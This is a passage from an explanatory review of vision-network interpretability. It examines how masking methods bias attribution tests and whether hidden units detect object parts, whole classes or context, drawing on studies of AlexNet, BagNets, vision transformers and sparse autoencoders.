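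Black fill led ResNet-50 to mistake prairie grouse for black grouse, and bee-eaters, which are colourful birds, for kites or vultures. The fill can also favour the correct answer. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses leaves a shape with their outline and usual colour, so the network may still give the right label. We might then wrongly conclude that it recognises sunglasses from the face around them.

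To test the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the labelled object in each picture, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This kept the mask's area and colour but destroyed its outline. It also uncovered parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking, which suggests that the intact outline had helped the network. Averaged over all classes, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one. The high accuracy with the broken mask is weaker evidence about outlines, because layer masking may help the network use the uncovered parts.

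Layer masking doesn't suit every network. Some training methods cover parts of the pictures with grey. When random patches were masked, a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 72.3 per cent with grey fill but only 60.5 per cent with layer masking.

Layer masking can also inflate the class score, because its final average divides the sum by the number of visible positions, while an ordinary network divides by all 49. In the invented example from the previous section, the whole dog scored about 2.3. If only the ear's 5 positions stay visible, with evidence of 8 at each, the ear scores 40/5 = 8, more than three times the whole dog's score. As with an enlarged crop, we should compare the unit's maximum activation rather than the class score.

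### How the fill affects LIME

LIME is an attribution method that relies on masking. It makes many copies of an image (1,000 in Jain and colleagues' tests) and masks a random selection of regions in each. It then fits a formula to the network's scores for the original label:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the weight wᵢ is that region's importance. If the fill changes the score, LIME attributes the change to the regions the fill covered.

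Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they agreed perfectly, but this was guaranteed because no fill colour enters the network, so it doesn't show that the rankings were right.

Another test removed the highest-ranked regions to see how quickly the label changed. ViT-S changed its label fastest when the test used its own LIME ranking. ResNet-50's own ranking did no better than another network's ranking or a random one. But this test also uses black patches, so we can't tell whether ResNet-50's ranking was bad or whether the patches would have kept even a good ranking from doing better.

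Balasubramanian and Feizi ran the same check on 512 images, always using grey to remove patches, whichever method LIME had used. After the top 20 patches were removed, ResNet-50's accuracy was 70.1 per cent if LIME had used black, 60.9 if it had used grey and 33.4 if it had used layer masking. LIME with layer masking therefore found the patches that mattered most, even though the check removed them with grey. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, LIME with black or grey marked parts of the cat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog".

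### What each fill leaves behind

| Method | What remains or appears in the input |
|---|---|
| Black or grey | a plain area with a sharp outline |
| Random pixels | an area of noise with a sharp outline |
| Blur | the colours and rough shapes of the original |
| Inpainting | new content, perhaps including what we removed |
| Layer masking | a narrow strip of extended content along the border |
| Dropped tokens | position codes that show where the gaps are |

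*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that Zhou and colleagues covered parts of images with random pixels because a plain grey square is more likely to add a feature that the network can detect. Random pixels may work for their 11-pixel patches, but when Jain and colleagues removed larger areas, random pixels, average colours and random colours all gave much the same results as black.

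Blur caused less missingness bias than the other fills. But Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a picture after blurring all of it. So if a unit still fires when we blur a dog in the image, the unit may not depend on the dog, or the blurred dog may be enough to activate it.

Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the hole with realistic content. This avoids the unnatural look of a plain fill, but Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a generator may redraw a dog's missing snout. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the generator Stable Diffusion to replace the most important patches with content that fits the classifier's second choice of label. The method replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Our ear test would need the generator to replace 97 per cent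 of the image, and it would most likely draw a dog around the ear. We could ask for a cushion instead, but then the unit's response might depend on the cushion.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts a fixed fill with a related method, which averages the network's output over many plausible contents for the hole, given the rest of the picture. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for an ear on a dog and 0 for an ear on anything else, and 95 of 100 plausible fillings show a dog. The average is 9.5, so removing the dog seems to lower the activation by only 0.5, although the unit depends on the dog completely. The method measures how much the dog adds to what the ear already implies. Testing whether the unit depends on the dog requires implausible combinations of ear and surroundings.

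### Is dropping a token neutral?

A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so we can leave patches out. We have to drop them before the first attention layer, which would mix their content into other tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias, and shows masked images that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not. But Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S had much less bias than ResNet-50 even when patches were blacked out instead of dropped. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further, so token dropping accounts for only part of the difference between the two networks.

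A transformer trained on full images has always received the full set of tokens. When we drop most of them, each remaining token gets a larger share of the attention, as the ear's patches did in the crop. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) tested whether this matters. They removed random patches in several ways, including ignoring their tokens and setting their pixels to zero, and measured how far the class probabilities moved from those for the full image. Most methods caused only small changes when less than a quarter of the patches were removed, but the changes were much larger when more were removed.

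Some of the change in a network's probabilities when patches are removed is legitimate, because the network has less to go on. To separate this from the effect of unfamiliar input, Covert and colleagues trained the network further on randomly masked images to match its own probabilities for the full images. Removing patches then changed the probabilities much less. The visible patches were the same before and after this training, so lost content can't explain the difference. After the training, setting pixels to zero worked about as well as ignoring tokens, which suggests that training on incomplete images matters more than how patches are removed.

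Jain and colleagues had concluded that transformers need no such retraining. The two studies used different networks, images and measures. Jain and colleagues mainly looked at the top label, which can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change a lot. A unit's activation is graded, like those probabilities, so the other study's stricter measure is the better guide for testing units. In the medical tests by Sridhar and colleagues, making a transformer ignore the masked patches reduced the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150 on the same collection as before.

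The position codes can also reveal the shape of the gap. Covert and colleagues removed the most important patches from images and trained new classifiers on what was left. These classifiers were more accurate than expected, probably because the gap showed the missing object's shape and location. Accuracy fell faster without position codes. An ordinary transformer has not been trained on such gaps, so it may not use this information.

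### What masks do to hidden units

These tests all measure class predictions, but a mask can affect a unit differently from the class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded both the total activation of one fifth-layer channel and the probability of the correct class. In one picture, the channel responded mainly to faces, while the probability depended on the dog. A mask can therefore alter the unit we are testing without changing the class score.

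Balasubramanian and Feizi show activations from an early layer of ResNet-50 for a dog photograph with a square hole. Filling the hole with grey produces non-zero activations inside it after a few layers. Setting the hole to zero at every layer produces a bright band along its top edge, and extending the visible content into the hole removes this band. The band is the same false edge as in our filter example, here in a real network, though they show it for only one picture.

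*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compares units in a convolutional network with neurons in a part of the brain that responds to shapes. A unit's response dropped as black blocks covered more of its preferred shape. Blurring the blocks made the drop smaller. The blocks' hard edges may have caused some of the drop, but blurring may also have let more of the shape show through.

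Covering a single patch of an image seems to have little effect on the network as a whole. For an experiment with human participants, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) took the images that most activated a unit and placed a 90 × 90 pixel square where it lowered the activation most or least. In a control test, this changed the network's overall activity only marginally. But the square covers about 16 per cent of a 224 × 224 pixel image, far less than we would have to cover to isolate the ear.

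Because so much of the masked image is fill, the dog-ear test needs a control image with the same mask but plain fur in place of the ear. If the unit fires for the ear but not for the fur, whether the fill is black, grey or noise, then it doesn't need the rest of the dog to fire. If it fires for neither, the result is harder to interpret, because either the missing dog or the unfamiliar input could be the cause.

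## Do units detect parts, or the classes to which the parts belong?

An ImageNet classifier that receives only our cropped ear will most likely label it as some breed of dog. A unit inside the network may still have detected the ear. None of the 1,000 labels is for an animal's ear, so even a network with a perfect ear unit must give the crop some other label.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 9 whenever the image contains an ear of this shape, whatever the ear is attached to. The last layer multiplies this activation by a separate weight for each class, say 0.6 for "Labrador retriever", 0.1 for "tabby cat" and −0.2 for "teapot". The ear alone then adds 5.4 to the Labrador score and 0.9 to the tabby score, and subtracts 1.8 from the teapot score. The network labels the crop "Labrador retriever", although the unit is a part detector, meaning that it responds to a part wherever the part occurs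 and to little else. The weights leading out of the unit determine the evidence it supplies for each class, but what it detects depends on everything leading into it, so we have to record the unit's own activation to find out whether it detects parts or classes.

Some engineers have assumed that hidden channels detect parts. Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used parts to classify birds, pets and flowers, though nobody had marked the parts in the training pictures. For each channel, they found the pixel with the greatest effect on the channel's average output and treated it as the location of a part. They kept the channels whose locations formed a consistent arrangement across pictures, which removed many that responded to the background. One channel they show has high outputs at the heads of both birds and dogs. A head detector would behave this way, but two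 pictures are weak evidence, and a channel can help to locate heads even if it also responds to other things.

### Turning filters into part detectors

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this assumption. They selected 105 kinds of part from 16 classes of object in PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet pictures and then to detect 20 kinds of object. They examined whole channels, which they call filters.

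To use a filter as a detector, the researchers counted each peak in its activation map as a detection, scored by the activation at the peak. They used the receptive field as a first guess at the box around the part. This guess is usually poor, because a fifth-layer receptive field is square and covers most of the object. So for each filter and part pair, they fitted a regression, a formula that moves and resizes the box based on the peak's position and the activations around it. A detection was correct if the new box overlapped the part's real box by at least 40 per cent, using the same overlap measure as *Network Dissection*.

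They then computed each filter's average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A filter scores high only if it detects most instances of the part and rarely responds as strongly to anything else. The best single fifth-layer filter for each part scored 6.1 on average without the regression and 19.0 with it.

Much of this gain is fair, since a filter can respond to an ear even if its receptive field is far wider than an ear. But the regression also inflates some filters' scores. AlexNet's 11-pixel first-layer filters are too small to recognise a cow's torso, and all of them scored zero for it without the regression, but the best one scored 43.1 with it. Each test picture was a close crop of one object, so a cow's torso was nearly always large and near the middle, and a large box around a central peak would often overlap it. A high score for a large part is therefore weak evidence that a filter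 detects that part.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also searched for the best combination of filters for each part, because one filter may cover only some of the ways a part can look. This raised the average in the fifth layer to 24.2. They counted a part as represented in the network if its best combination scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. Cat heads scored 59.1 and horse torsos 72.3, but cat ears scored only about 20 and horse ears 6.6. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of all instances, but many of these combinations also fired often on other things.

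The test conditions made it easier for filters to score well, because the pictures came from the network's own training set and the tests for cat ears used only pictures of cats. The score therefore measures how well a filter distinguishes a cat's ears from the rest of the cat. A filter that responds to ears on any animal could score the same as one that responds only to cat ears.

### Do the same filters fire across classes?

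Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that some filters that were good at detecting car wheels were also good at detecting bicycle wheels, as we would expect from a wheel detector. Another filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The researchers suggest that it responds to some more complex pattern that people don't notice. Wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of an object and usually touch the ground, so the filter may respond to the place where an object meets the ground. In that case it would depend on context as well as on the part.

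Two expert annotators found the second filter when they judged the filters by eye. For each of the 256 fifth-layer filters and each of the 16 classes, an annotator looked at the ten pictures of that class that activated the filter most, with the active area highlighted. A filter counted as responding to something if the highlighted area covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten pictures. On average, 7 per cent of the filters responded to a part of the class in question, 3 per cent to a background such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. For about 78 per cent, the annotators could not identify anything that the filter responded to. These are averages per class, so the share of filters that respond to a part in at least one class could be well above 7 per cent.

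By this standard, 59 of the 105 parts had a filter, compared with 34 by average precision. Ten strongly activating pictures are an easier test than a whole collection because they leave out the weaker responses and most of the false alarms.

How well a network represents parts also depends on the task it was trained on. The best combinations of fifth-layer filters averaged 23.2 in an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's objects, but 18.1 in one trained to recognise scenes. Sand and sky may be more useful than the parts of any object for recognising a beach.

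### Parts that are useful for the class

To find out which filters a class score depends on, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's activations to zero in turn and measured how much the score fell. They called a filter discriminative for a class if the average fall was more than twice the standard deviation over all the filters. About 9 of the 256 filters were discriminative for a given class. Setting these 9 to zero lowered the class score, which averaged 69.2, by 48.6 points, and setting all the others to zero lowered it by only 28.8.

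About 40 per cent of the discriminative filters responded to a part of the class, almost six times the share among all filters. Another 30 per cent responded to pieces of parts, groups of parts or similar patterns, and 4 per cent responded to the background. This may explain why earlier researchers, who looked at selected filters, thought that part detectors were common.

Over the 16 classes, 105 different filters were discriminative (coincidentally, there were also 105 parts). If each class has about 9 discriminative filters, each filter matters for only 1.4 classes on average. This does not establish that the filters are tied to classes, because a filter's effect on a class score also depends on its outgoing weights. A filter could fire on the wheels of every vehicle and still matter mainly for bicycles.

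They also covered one part at a time to see how much each contributes to its class score. The doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and the windows for buses. Parts that mattered more for the class also had better detectors (a correlation of 0.65), so the network seems to represent parts better if they help it recognise a class. But large parts also mattered more (a correlation of 0.87), partly because covering them removes more of the picture, and the regression favours large parts too. We can't tell how much of the link between usefulness and detection comes from size.

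If most filters don't follow a part, they might respond to whole classes instead. Gale and colleagues looked for such units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. For each unit, they found the class and the activation threshold that gave the highest value of:

informedness = (share of the class above the threshold) + (share of other images below it) − 1

A perfect class detector would score 1, and the Monarch unit scored 0.82, but more than 99 per cent of the images above its threshold showed something other than a Monarch. This is partly because only 1,241 of the 721,536 images showed Monarchs. A unit that fired for 90 per cent of Monarchs and 5 per cent of other images would have about 1,100 hits and 36,000 false alarms, so 97 per cent of the images it fired for would not show a Monarch.

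They also measured what share of a class's images activated a unit more strongly than every image from every other class. The highest share was 8 per cent. This is a strict test, since one unusual picture among hundreds of thousands can greatly lower a unit's score, but a unit that responded to the class itself should have scored much higher. The units that *Network Dissection* ranked as the best "bus" units in two other networks were no more selective. The units more likely respond to features that several classes share, some of which may be parts.

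### How small a piece can carry class evidence

Funke and colleagues searched for minimal crops using BagNet-33, a network from Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). Brendel and Bethge limited ResNet-50's receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't widen the receptive field. The network computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the patch's evidence for each class. The class score is the average of this evidence over all patches. The evidence from a patch doesn't depend on anything outside it, so a BagNet can't use the rest of the image to determine whether an ear is on a dog.

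BagNets nevertheless classify photographs well. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2 per cent of the picture, the correct label was among the top five for 87.6 per cent of the test images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet.

Brendel and Bethge looked at the image patches that gave the most evidence for each class. For flamingos, these mostly showed the beak, a part of the bird. For book jackets, they showed printed text, so the network also mistook T-shirts and websites with writing on them for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, many patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in these photographs are usually holding up a fish they have caught. A unit that detects fingers could therefore give strong evidence for "tench", but it would be wrong to call it a detector of the tench or of any part of the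 tench.

They also point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle would. As with the enlarged ear, the score rises with the number of positions that supply evidence.

Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of a picture, so those parts needn't contribute independently to the class score. Brendel and Bethge tested this by replacing a set of patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. If distant patches contribute independently, the separate changes in the class score add up to the change from replacing them all. They add up exactly in a BagNet if the patches are far enough apart, and they nearly did in VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks the patches interacted more. So in VGG-16 an ear may add about as much to the class score with or without the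 more distant parts of the dog, but we can't assume this for a deeper network. The test measured only class scores, so a hidden unit in VGG-16 may still respond only when both the ear and the rest of the dog are present.

In another test, they covered the 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels that a BagNet ranked highest, about 13 per cent of the picture. With BagNet-17's ranking, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.26 in ResNet-50. The best of four attribution methods, which were applied directly to the tested networks, lowered it to 0.16 and 0.38. Ordinary networks therefore seem to rely on many of the same small regions as BagNets, although the masks themselves may have lowered the probabilities further.

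### Class labels from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, reduced pictures to pixels that don't form recognisable parts. Starting with a whole picture, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, until only a small share of the pixels was left. Five per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture is about 51 pixels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet18, a small version of ResNet. With ten classes, guessing would give about 10 per cent.

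| Pixels shown | Network trained on full pictures | Network trained on pictures reduced the same way |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2 | – |
| 5 per cent, chosen by the procedure | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| 5 per cent, chosen at random | 10.1 | 51.3 |

Four people who saw the chosen pixels named the right class for only 19.2 per cent of the pictures.

The procedure makes this result less surprising. The network first processes the whole picture, and the procedure then searches an enormous number of possible masks for one that preserves the network's classification. The chosen pixels are partly specific to that network. When Carter and colleagues gave them to another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, it classified only 25.8 per cent of the pictures correctly.

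They argue that the pixels nevertheless contain real patterns, because new networks trained on the reduced pictures classify reduced test pictures almost perfectly. But the choice of pixels may reveal the first network's answer, for example if the procedure tends to keep pixels in different places for ships and frogs. The new classifiers that Covert and colleagues trained on incomplete pictures probably also benefited from the shape of the gaps. The positions of randomly chosen pixels can't reveal the answer, and a network trained on such pixels still reached 51.3 per cent. So even scattered pixels contain some real class evidence, though perhaps much less than the 95 per cent figure suggests.

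Carter and colleagues used a faster version of the procedure on ImageNet, masking many pixels at a time. The network Inception v3 needed only about 9 per cent of the pixels, on average, to reach 90 per cent confidence. The remaining pixels were often outside the labelled object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a pizza they were mainly on the plate and the table. So when a network confidently labels a masked picture "dog", that doesn't show that it detected an ear or any other part of a dog.

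### A two-by-two test

To find out whether a unit responds to the part or to the class, we can vary the two independently and record the activation for all four combinations. The table gives invented activations for two units:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with an ear | 9 | 9 |
| Dog without an ear | 7 | 1 |
| Ear without a dog | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

The strongest pictures for both units would show dogs with ears, so both could get the name "dog ear". For unit A, we calculate the part effect by averaging what the ear adds with and without the dog, and the class effect by averaging what the dog adds with and without the ear:

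part effect = ((9 − 7) + (3 − 1)) / 2 = 2

class effect = ((9 − 3) + (7 − 1)) / 2 = 6

Unit A therefore responds mainly to dogs, and the ear adds a little. For unit B both effects are 4.5, which could suggest that the ear and the dog each add to the activation separately. But the ear adds 8 if there is a dog and only 1 if there isn't. The difference between these two numbers is called the interaction:

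interaction = (9 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 7

For unit A the interaction is (9 − 7) − (3 − 1) = 0. Unit B needs both the ear and the dog, but we can see this only if we calculate the interaction as well as the two averages. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes units by logical combinations of concepts, and "ear AND dog" would suit unit B.

A unit can show an interaction without having a special mechanism for combinations. Suppose a unit starts at −4 and adds 4 for an ear and 4 for a dog. Its total is 4 with both, 0 with either one alone and −4 with neither. If the network then sets negative totals to zero, the activations are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an interaction of 4. The unit fires only if both are present, although it has only added up evidence. To find out whether a unit does more than add, we should also record its total before the network sets negative values to zero.

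The pictures for such a test need care because of the problems with crops and masks. We could paste a patch of the same size and shape into the same place in a photograph of a dog and one of a cushion. In one version of each photograph the patch would show an ear, and in the other it would show plain fur. All four pictures would then contain a patch with an edge, and the ear would have the same size and position wherever it appears. The edge may still stand out more on a cushion than on a dog, so we would need many dogs, many cushions and several other backgrounds.

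Even then, a part effect can have two explanations. Unit A may respond to the ear because it is an ear, or because an ear is evidence of a dog. If a dog's nose on the cushion raises the activation just as much, the unit probably responds to anything typical of dogs. If a cat's ear raises it that much and a dog's nose doesn't, the unit probably responds to ears.

### Part and context in newer networks

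Researchers have also found units that resemble part detectors or class detectors in newer networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 hand-labelled sparse-autoencoder features from three transformers. Early layers had more features for colours, lines and small local patterns, and later layers had more for objects. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) mentions that Dorszewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformer neurons, with edges and colours in early layers and object parts and categories in later ones.

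*SALVE* (2025) reports strongly class-specific features in ResNet-18 and in the transformer ViT-B/16, based on each feature's average activation for each class. Heat maps for two of the transformer's features highlight a church and an English springer spaniel. The averages alone can't show whether a feature detects a class or only a part, because a feature that responds only to the springer's long ears would also have a high average for springers and a low one for churches. The heat maps highlight the whole object, which fits a class feature better, but they don't show whether the feature would respond to a springer with its ears hidden.

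*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations of vision models should be testable through controlled experiments. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such tests on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier further trained to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. It classified 92.2 per cent of the test images correctly. Its last feature maps have 7 × 7 positions with 768 channels each, and Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations at each position.

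Sharma then collected the 50 patches that activated each feature most and selected eight features with a recognisable theme. The table shows six of them. The last two columns give the average drop in the feature's activation after Sharma blurred either the patch itself or the 3 × 3 block of patches around it:

| What most of the patches show | Most common family | Its share of the 50 patches | Drop, patch blurred | Drop, block blurred |
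|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear landing gear, sometimes the engine | Boeing 737 | 100% | 0.832 | 1.807 |
| Landing-gear strut, areas of fuselage and near the engine | Dash 8 | 100% | 0.204 | 1.385 |
| Wing and areas near the engine | Boeing 747 | 100% | 0.166 | 1.308 |
| Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82 | 98% | 0.183 | 1.220 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream | 90% | 0.132 | 1.625 |
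| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330 | 36% | 0.382 | 1.461 |

None of the eight features matched a single part cleanly, and Sharma describes some as combinations of a part and its context. The landing-gear feature is the closest to our dog-ear problem. Aircraft of every family have landing gear, but the feature's 50 strongest patches all came from the Boeing 737. The feature may respond only when the rest of a 737 is present, or it may respond to details of the gear that only this family has. We could use the two-by-two test to distinguish these explanations, pasting 737 gear onto another aircraft and other gear onto a 737. The 98 per cent figure for the biplane struts is less informative. If the collection holds few other biplanes, most of the strongest patches would come from the DH-82 even if the feature responded to any strut.

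Blurring the patch lowered the activation by an average of 0.310 across the eight features, and blurring the block lowered it by 1.578. Blurring a random patch elsewhere in the picture lowered it by only 0.033, and blurring a random block by only 0.286. Sharma concludes that the features often involve the surroundings of the patch. That is plausible, but one patch covers only 1/49 of the picture, and a part such as a landing gear or a row of windows can extend beyond it. The larger drop from blurring the block may therefore come from losing the rest of the same part.

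Blurring the block around the landing gear also lowered the network's score for "Boeing 737" by 4.303. But when Sharma set the landing-gear feature to zero at all 49 positions and left the picture unchanged, the score fell by only 0.073. None of the eight features changed any predictions when removed this way. So a feature can respond most strongly to one class and still supply very little of the evidence for it. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over many features, and in a dictionary of 8,192, several others may well respond to the same landing gear. Sharma picked these eight features by hand, so it is unclear how common such features are.

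## How do surroundings and the arrangement of parts affect recognition?

The two-by-two test treats the rest of the dog as either present or absent. But a picture could also contain all the parts of a dog in the wrong places, with an ear below the tail. An ear's context therefore includes both the background, such as the lawn, and the layout, meaning where the dog's other parts are relative to the ear. A network can be sensitive to one but not the other. A BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, would give a dog with shuffled parts nearly the same score as an intact one. The lawn could still raise that score if the dogs in the network's training pictures often stood on grass.

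### The same pieces as two animals

Testing the effect of layout alone requires pictures that contain the same parts in different arrangements. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of such pictures for *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each picture consists of 16 square pieces in a 4 × 4 grid. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

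The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the wolf arrangement and once for the elephant arrangement. The researchers rearranged the pieces of the second estimate to match the first and added the two estimates, so the pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

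They made 72 pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that ignored the layout would give both pictures the same label, so it would never get a whole pair right. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, including these four (figures in per cent):

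| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | labelled pictures | 61.28 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled pictures | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 84.1 | 61.11 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with captions | 74.96 | 77.78 |

ViT-B/16 recognised both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs and the SigLIP model in 56, although the two have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. They have the same basic design, so the difference probably comes from their training. Both the training pictures and the training tasks differed, and we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

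A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A network that recognised each picture of a pair independently, with a probability of one half, would score 25 per cent, about the same as ViT-B/16. Such a network would be using the layout but failing on many pictures for other reasons. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, which may be unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs.

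The high scores show that some networks use the arrangement, though perhaps not all of it. Moving the pieces creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these seams. Doshi and colleagues reject this explanation because three BagNets, whose patches can straddle a seam, scored only 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. But a BagNet's patches are at most 33 pixels wide and the pieces are 64, so no patch contains a whole piece. Another network might recognise a wolf from three neighbouring pieces that form its head, wherever the other 13 are. The networks also received only the central 224 by 224 pixels of each 256 by 256 picture, which trims the outer pieces, so the two pictures of a pair don't contain exactly the same pixels.

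### Blocking attention between distant patches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can block the exchange over particular distances. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into 16 × 16 patches. They changed the attention in part of the network at a time, in one of two ways:

- Each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically.
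- Each patch could draw only on patches farther away than that.

The class token, which summarizes the image, could still draw on everything. The experiment measured how much the class token and the Configural Shape Score changed.

Restricting patches in the middle layers to information from their neighbours changed the class token substantially and lowered the score sharply. The same restriction did much less harm in early and late layers. Restricting patches to information from distant patches changed almost nothing in any layer. ViT-B/16, which scored lower, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that early layers process each patch mostly by itself, middle layers reinterpret it using the others, and late layers collect the results.

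However, the two restrictions also differ in how many patches they block. The first leaves only the 13 patches within two steps, counting the patch itself, and the second leaves the other 243 of the 256. This could account for part of the difference in their effects. We could check by letting each patch draw on 13 distant patches, or on 13 chosen at random.

"Distant" information can also come from fairly close by. Two steps are 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so the first restriction blocks information from the rest of the same piece as well as from other pieces. The experiment shows that the middle layers need information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood, but not how far beyond.

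### What happens to a single piece?

Suppose one piece serves as an ear in the wolf and as a fold of skin in the elephant. Following that piece's tokens through the network in both pictures would give the most direct evidence of how context affects them. If the tokens stayed the same, the network would be representing the piece independently of the animal. If they diverged, we could see at which layer the layout began to change them.

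Doshi and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but they did compare representations of whole pictures. They used 60 pairs of each of three kinds: the same pieces forming different animals, different pieces forming different animals, and different pieces forming the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, another network trained with captions, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar representations. Shortly after the middle layers, the representations of pictures of the same animal started to become more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67 per cent on the anagrams, shared pieces mattered most throughout. But a whole-picture representation could change in this way even if the tokens for each piece stayed the same, because a late layer could combine the unchanged tokens with information about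 where the pieces are.

An attribution test comes closer to showing how arrangement affects a single piece. The researchers computed attribution maps for both pictures of a pair in DINOv2, then rearranged one map in the same way as the pieces. The result didn't match the other map, so a piece's contribution depends on the arrangement. However, the two maps explain different answers, "wolf" and "elephant", so a unit could respond identically to the piece in both pictures and still supply different amounts of evidence for each answer.

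*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers a way to separate what a token represents from where it is. It divides each token's activation vector into three parts:

activation = overall mean + position effect + content

A token's position effect is the average activation at its position over many pictures, minus the overall mean, and its content is what remains. Token content stayed highly correlated between early and late layers in a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, but changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2. In the paper's example, the ViT-B/16 would refine an eye into a sharper eye, while DINOv2 would place it within a face. This reading is plausible, but a token's content can also change without information from other patches, because each layer transforms every token individually after the attention step.

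The same method would help with the missing anagram test. We could subtract the position effect from a piece's tokens in both pictures and compare what remains. ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model would suit this test because their patches are 16 pixels wide, so each piece holds exactly 4 × 4 patches. Some of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches would cross the seams between pieces, so moving a piece would change the contents of some patches.

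### Recognising a class from the background

Across the 86 networks, those with higher Configural Shape Scores also tended to rely more on the object and less on the background (correlation 0.76). Using the arrangement of parts and using the background therefore do not reflect a single general tendency to use context.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, tested what networks can do with the background alone. They took eight collections of plant pictures and trained four convolutional networks on whole pictures from each. For the test they cut five patches of 20 × 20 pixels from every picture, one at each corner and one in the centre, and enlarged them to full size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the networks and, for the patches, over the five positions:

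| Collection | Classes | Guessing | Whole pictures | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0 | 93.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 33.6 |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1 | 77.5 | 16.9 |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7 | 87.5 | 12.9 |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 0.98 | 86.2 | 1.7 |

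Accuracy on the patches is above chance for six of the eight collections, and for WeedCrop it seems almost as high as on whole pictures. But chance here means guessing evenly among the classes, which is too low a standard if one class is much more common. If 90 per cent of the pictures show a crop, a network that labels every patch "crop" will be right 90 per cent of the time without using anything in the patch.

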